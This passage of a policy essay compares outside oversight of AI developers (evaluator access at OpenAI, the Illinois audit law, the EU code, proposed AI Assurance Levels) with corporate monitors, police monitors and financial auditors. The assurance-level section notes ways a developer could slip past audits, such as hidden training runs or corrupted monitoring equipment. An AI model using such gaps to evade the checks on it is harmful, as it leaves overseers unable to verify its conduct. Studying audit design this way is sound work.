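Apollo's conflict of interest could instead push it toward finding faults. It is now a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and sells a tool called Watcher that monitors AI agents. A report that OpenAI's own monitoring misses things would be good publicity for this rival product. Critics in Oakland and Maricopa suspected their court monitor of a similar interest in finding faults. None of this shows that any of the four has slanted a finding, but it does mean that the published reports should include enough evidence for others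 to check. OpenAI has kept the right to redact that evidence.

### The opening months of a monitorship

Relations between AI companies and the evaluators working inside them most resemble the first few months of a monitorship, when the two sides are still arguing over the work plan. The term "employee level access" was as vague as the settlements Perrelli described, and the companies and evaluators now disagree about what it meant. As at Apple, relations are worse between leaders than between their staff. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and generous with their time during a very busy period.

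METR and OpenAI, however, have worked together since the tests of GPT-4, so the new and more demanding terms apply to an existing relationship. The changes in tone that METR and Redwood made to the Hugging Face report could be read as signs of capture, as could evaluators' acceptance of a scope they had just called too small. Meinke's complaint is evidence against capture, because an overseer that had come to serve OpenAI's interests would be unlikely to accuse it in public less than a month after signing.

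The short terms may do more damage than either hostility or friendliness. Bromwich got very little done in his first six months at Apple, which is longer than Apollo's four-month term or Transluce's six-week term. Each agreement also ends just as the evaluator is learning how the company works, and the company can then decide whether to offer another. Transluce has been told to expect broader access in its second round. In the fee calculation, the risk of dismissal tempts an auditor to keep quiet, and a company that renews every few months can decline to renew instead of dismissing the evaluator.

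In Oakland, the city ignored its monitor for nine years because it faced no consequences. Evaluators inside AI companies are not backed by the threat of a court-appointed receiver, and few could survive long without the companies' cooperation. Apollo's report will probably be the first real test. If it says the access was too narrow to support a conclusion, people will be able to see whether OpenAI widens the access and invites Apollo back.

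## Legal rules and proposed standards for appointment, pay, tenure and access

OpenAI's four evaluators each had to negotiate terms with the company before examining it. Monitors and auditors in older fields usually start from terms written by a prosecutor, regulator or legislature, and lawmakers have begun to write such terms for AI. Most of these rules remove one kind of pressure on the overseer and create another.

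The table compares seven sets of rules. The first four cover established kinds of oversight. The next two, an Illinois law (SB 315) and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, cover AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed the last set.

| Rules | Who appoints | Who pays | How long | What the overseer may see | Who publishes | Who checks the overseer |
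|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US corporate monitors (2025 policy) | Prosecutors, from three to five candidates the company names | Company, within a budget prosecutors approve | Varies by agreement | Varies by agreement | Usually nobody | Prosecutors |
| US police monitors (2021 policy) | Judge, after public comment | City, up to a yearly cap | Two or three years, renewable | Varies by decree | Monitor | Judge |
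| US company accounts (Sarbanes-Oxley Act) | Committee of the company's board | Company | Five years for the lead partner, no limit for the firm | Accounts and the records behind them | Company, with the auditor's opinion | A dedicated audit regulator |
| Large online platforms (EU Digital Services Act) | Platform | Platform | At most ten years running | All relevant data and premises | Platform, with redactions | No dedicated body |
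| AI developers (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | No limit | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer, with redactions | No dedicated body |
| AI developers (EU code) | Developer | Left open | Varies by evaluation | Enough for the evaluation | Developer, in summary | No dedicated body |
| Proposed AI audits | Company, on standard terms | Company at first, someone else for the most thorough audits | Weeks to continuous | More at each level | Company, if the auditor confirms the summary is fair | A new audit regulator |

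### Corporate monitors

The Justice Department had no common rules for corporate monitors until March 2008, after the controversy over John Ashcroft's fee. Morford (2008), then acting deputy attorney general, set out nine principles in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*. The first concern was favouritism. A committee that included an ethics adviser had to consider the candidates, so that no prosecutor could choose alone, and the deputy attorney general's office had to approve the choice. The company had to promise not to hire the monitor for a year after the job ended.

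The Morford memo gave monitors some protection in disagreements. A company could reject a monitor's recommendation, but the monitor or the company then had to report the rejection and the company's reasons to prosecutors. Monitors would normally take evidence that implicated senior managers straight to prosecutors. Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something serves a similar purpose, but Apollo has no prosecutor to report to.

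The Justice Department's 2008 principles set no limit on monitors' fees. In 2010, after companies complained to the Government Accountability Office, Acting Deputy Attorney General Gary Grindler added that agreements should explain what role the department could play in disputes.

Policy on whether to appoint a monitor has since moved back and forth. In 2023, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*, prosecutors were to weigh ten factors, with no presumption for or against a monitor. In May 2025, the head of the Criminal Division replaced that guidance with the *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). Prosecutors must now consider whether a repeat offence would significantly affect US interests, whether another regulator could provide the oversight, and whether the company can test its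 own compliance programme.

If prosecutors still want a monitor, the agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rate. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, then an updated estimate before each phase, which prosecutors must approve. The monitor cannot be paid more without written permission. These rules would have prevented much of the dispute over Bromwich's fees at Apple.

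However, a monitor who finds an unexpected problem must now justify the extra hours to officials whose policy is to keep costs down. The company also receives the budget, including the expected staff and hours, and may be able to work out from it where the monitor will look least. A reserve for unplanned work, which prosecutors could release without telling the company, would ease both problems.

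Galeotti also requires the company, the monitor and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year. He presents these meetings as protection against "monitor overreach", but they could also help a monitor. At Apple, compulsory meetings could have brought the company's grievances and its refusals to share information into the open within months. But a monitor who has to face the company in front of prosecutors may raise only the complaints that seem safe. Prosecutors can reduce that risk by also talking to each side separately.

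The company now names three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. It must promise not to employ or be affiliated with the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. This stops the company from rewarding the monitor with a job, but the monitor may still hope to appear on another company's list. The earlier practice of choosing former prosecutors had the opposite problem, because it favoured people the government already trusted.

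The 2025 policy has also affected tenure. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that some monitorships ended early and others stayed in place. Morford had allowed monitorships to end early when circumstances changed, such as when the company sold the business where the crime occurred. When a monitorship ends early because policy changed, the company learns that waiting out the monitor may work sooner than it expected.

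### Police monitors

The U.S. Department of Justice wrote separate rules for police monitors. Its *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) followed more than 50 listening sessions with monitors, police chiefs, campaigners, academics and others. Associate Attorney General Vanita Gupta drafted the rules, and Attorney General Merrick Garland approved them that September.

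Several of the proposed standards answer complaints like those about Warshaw in Oakland. Under these standards, decrees should cap the monitor's yearly fees and make the bills public; nobody had published a detailed breakdown of Warshaw's. The lead monitor should oversee only one police force at a time, whereas Warshaw oversaw two. After two or three years, the judge should ask the parties and the public how the monitor has performed before deciding on reappointment. Within five years, the city should have a hearing where it can argue for release from oversight.

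Gupta also wanted judges to release departments from sections of a decree once they had complied with those sections for some time. This rewards a department before the whole decree ends and reduces the monitor's work. It can also leave completed reforms unmonitored, as happened with Oakland's deadline for misconduct investigations between 2015 and 2019.

A yearly cap limits how much a monitor can gain by staying, but a cap that is too low helps a city that produces records slowly, because the monitor's budget may run out before the records arrive. Gupta suggested that judges could adjust the cap based on the city's effort and progress. To discourage stalling, they would have to raise it when a city falls behind, but the city would then complain about paying more for a monitor who was failing it.

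A court monitor who wants another term needs the parties, including the city, to speak well of the work, a pressure that a monitor with an open-ended post does not face. But the judge makes the decision and the city's opinion is only one of several, so the pressure is weaker than it is for an evaluator whom a developer can decline to invite back.

Limiting monitors to one post at a time keeps them from dividing their attention between posts and may remove some suspicion about money, but it also makes experienced monitors scarcer. For this reason, Gupta allowed specialists to work on several teams, and wanted a "starter kit" and standard assessment tools so that newcomers could compete for the lead role.

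National FOP's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review* (2021) says the police union's feedback helped shape the 19 recommendations behind the rules. The rules did not satisfy the next administration. When the U.S. Department of Justice dropped the Louisville and Minneapolis cases in 2025, Harmeet Dhillon, who headed its Civil Rights Division, objected to handing power over policing to "unelected and unaccountable bureaucrats". Fee caps and public bills do not address that objection, which is about who should control policing. The rules applied only to future decrees, so dropping the two cases also removed two chances to see how well the rules work.

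Gupta's case for monitoring also relied partly on the Vera Institute's favourable early study of Pittsburgh, where the gains did not last. The 2021 rules call for departments to learn to monitor themselves before the decree ends, but do not require anyone to measure the results afterwards.

### Financial auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It put a committee of directors who do not work for the company in charge of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor. Managers therefore lost the power to dismiss an auditor who questioned their figures. However, the auditor's fees still come from the company, and the committee may depend on managers for much of what it knows.

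The Act also stopped audit firms from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. A firm can more easily tolerate losing a modest audit fee than losing a large consulting contract along with it. The auditor no longer learns about the company through that other work, but the work also gave it a reason to defend its own advice.

The lead partner and the partner who reviews the work must leave the audit after five years. Because the firm stays, it keeps its knowledge of the client, but it also still wants to keep the client. In 2011 the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, asked whether companies should have to change audit firms too. Most of the hundreds of replies opposed the idea, many citing cost and lost knowledge. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid the board from requiring such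 changes, and the board dropped the idea.

The audit regulator is the part of the Act with the fewest equivalents elsewhere. Its inspectors examine a sample of each large firm's audits every year. In their 2023 inspections, they found that firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones, but investors who read only the signed opinions would not have known of any problem.

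Audit firms can have reason to deceive their inspectors, however. The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so its auditors could tidy those files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Like Olken's village officials, the firm adapted once it knew what would be checked. A regulator of AI auditors would need to keep its choice of audits secret from people who may have worked alongside its own staff.

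### Yearly audits of large platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet duties such as assessing the risks their services create and explaining how they moderate content. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it related non-audit services in the year before the audit and must promise not to do so in the year after. No auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years running, and the fee may not depend on the result.

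Platforms must give auditors access to the data and premises they need and answer their questions. Platforms may remove confidential material from the published report, but must send the full version to the European Commission, which enforces the law. If auditors could not examine something, they must explain why.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the disputed matters. This is defensible because an auditor cannot easily rule on a legal question that the regulator has yet to settle, and the Commission can demand evidence itself. It is also much better to disclose the lack of a conclusion than to leave the matter out, as the public version of Facebook's privacy assessment did with Cambridge Analytica.

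Legal access to data does not settle what auditors should measure, which is the more lasting difficulty. The law sets broad duties, such as taking reasonable and effective steps against risks, and platforms write the benchmarks by which they judge their own compliance. An auditor can reject a benchmark, but without an accepted alternative it is easier to test whether the platform met its own.

### The Illinois audit law

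The Illinois law has the same weakness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires developers to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028 if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It was the only AI law in the United States that required this, according to DLA Piper (2026). California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

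The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which requires it, among other things, to follow its own published safety framework. None of OpenAI's four evaluators has that job. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security and the use of models inside the company. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often set them very high, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework permits too much.

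The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the law, but it may insist that they read material on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits address the fear of theft, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes. Keeping the notes locked on the premises would protect both sides.

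The developer publishes the report within 30 days, with a summary. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose even that much after their project at OpenAI. But the developer still makes the redactions, whereas the researchers who signed September's open letter wanted evaluators to control their own findings.

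State officials receive the redacted version too. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep a copy. In this respect the Illinois scheme is weaker than the platform audits to which another law firm, Cooley (2026), compares it. The attorney general could perhaps obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but might need to see it to decide whether to sue. But the law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to receive some.

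Illinois bars an auditor and the company it audits from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. Gujarat's old system could also have met the payment condition. Illinois has none of the safeguards in the other schemes, such as a time limit, a ban on consulting, a licence for auditors or a body to inspect their work. It is also unclear whether a commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

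The whistleblower protection also has a gap. Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but this rule does not cover reports to the auditor. Other state law may protect employees who make such reports, but after the dismissals at OpenAI, explicit protection would have been worthwhile.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The fine is a much weaker threat than the cutoff that made audits matter in Gujarat, though a public lawsuit may worry a developer more than the fine.

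### The European code and federal proposals

The EU's code asks companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models before and after release. A company is exempt if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are few, but it gives a reluctant company a reason to define "qualified" strictly. Signing the code is voluntary and makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

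Members of Congress from both parties have made different proposals for who should test AI models. DLA Piper notes that independent audits are under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The VET AI Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would have the federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further that year with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme.

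A government programme would end the developer's power to choose its tester, which the Illinois law leaves in place. But the programme would depend on the administration in office, and federal support can end quickly, as it did for the Louisville and Minneapolis decrees. Guidelines for private evaluators would survive a change of government more easily but would not require any developer to use them. If a federal law is passed, Illinois officials may accept compliance with it in place of the state's own requirements, provided that it includes audits at least roughly as strict.

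### AI Assurance Levels

None of these AI rules specifies how sure an auditor should be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough investigation. These levels also cover the company's records, staff and decisions, while Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe only what an evaluator can do with a model.

An **AAL-1** audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor questions the model with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible, reads documents and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between a company's policy and its paperwork. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and would probably miss a deliberate deception. Some recent outside assessments have reached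 this level.

An **AAL-2** audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests, reads records of release decisions, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. Huawei's engineers in Banbury could not make that last check. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but assumes that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones, and could miss a secret training run. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for this level, but the scope of its work appears too narrow.

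An **AAL-3** audit lasts for years and could cost several million dollars a year. Auditors can examine any system or decision, read internal messages about safety and study the models' internals. They also track the company's computing power, much as a financial auditor tracks cash, to find undisclosed training runs. Several accredited auditors take part, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body reads the full reports. A sophisticated deception could still succeed, for example by corrupting the monitoring equipment. Years of contact also bring the familiarity that worried Moore and colleagues, so it is very important that the second and third auditors are independent.

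**AAL-4** should hold up even if a rich and determined company, or a government, tries to cheat. Separate teams make surprise inspections, special hardware records how the computers are used, and employees can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control verification and think a US-China agreement might need something like AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best, but thought heavy investment might make both levels possible in 2027.

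The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of the most advanced AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if governments required audits. The paper also proposes strict rules for auditors that would make this work harder to get, including public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on moving between audit firms and developers. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

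### Payment, accreditation and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues accept that AI companies will pay for many of their own audits at first, and consider this dangerous even when the fee does not depend on the result. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers as other possible payers, without choosing one. The levy would be most like the central fund in the Gujarat trial. Insurers, whom Joshua Ronen proposed as payers for financial audits, would care only about losses they had to cover, and some have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

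In other fields, auditors often have to keep any one client below 10 or 15 per cent of their income. An AI evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from leading developers would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent, and there are hardly that many leading developers. The rule would push evaluators to find other work, which could come from less advanced AI companies or could create new conflicts of interest.

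A licensing scheme would help keep out incompetent auditors and let a regulator revoke the licences of dishonest ones. It would also favour large firms that can handle the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, as of early 2026, Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. Brundage and colleagues would let unlicensed specialists work under a licensed lead auditor. This would keep the specialists' expertise, but their findings would have to pass through the lead auditor, which might be a consulting firm that is a business partner of the developer. Giving specialists the right to publish a dissent would be a simple safeguard.

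They also want an audit regulator modelled on the accounting board, with members appointed by several governments so that no single one controls it. It could check an audit by having another team repeat it with the same access, like the backchecks in Gujarat. Small auditors might still refuse the riskiest work for fear that a developer would sue them over a bad report, so Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. If the protection is too wide, neither the auditor nor the developer may be liable when a model that passed its audit does harm.

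Developers are more cautious. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and as an addition to internal work. It describes three uses: confirming a company's tests, trying different ones, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. The forum's objections are practical. Few organisations can do the work securely, no technical standards exist, repeating a full set of tests is expensive, and sharing the methods can expose trade secrets. Models also give different answers to the same question, so an honestly repeated test may not match the original result.

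These are good reasons to start with modest audits and to protect secrets, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide when an audit is appropriate. Auditors are scarce partly because nobody is required to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the necessary expertise. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a rule demanding more audits than good auditors can perform will produce careless audits.
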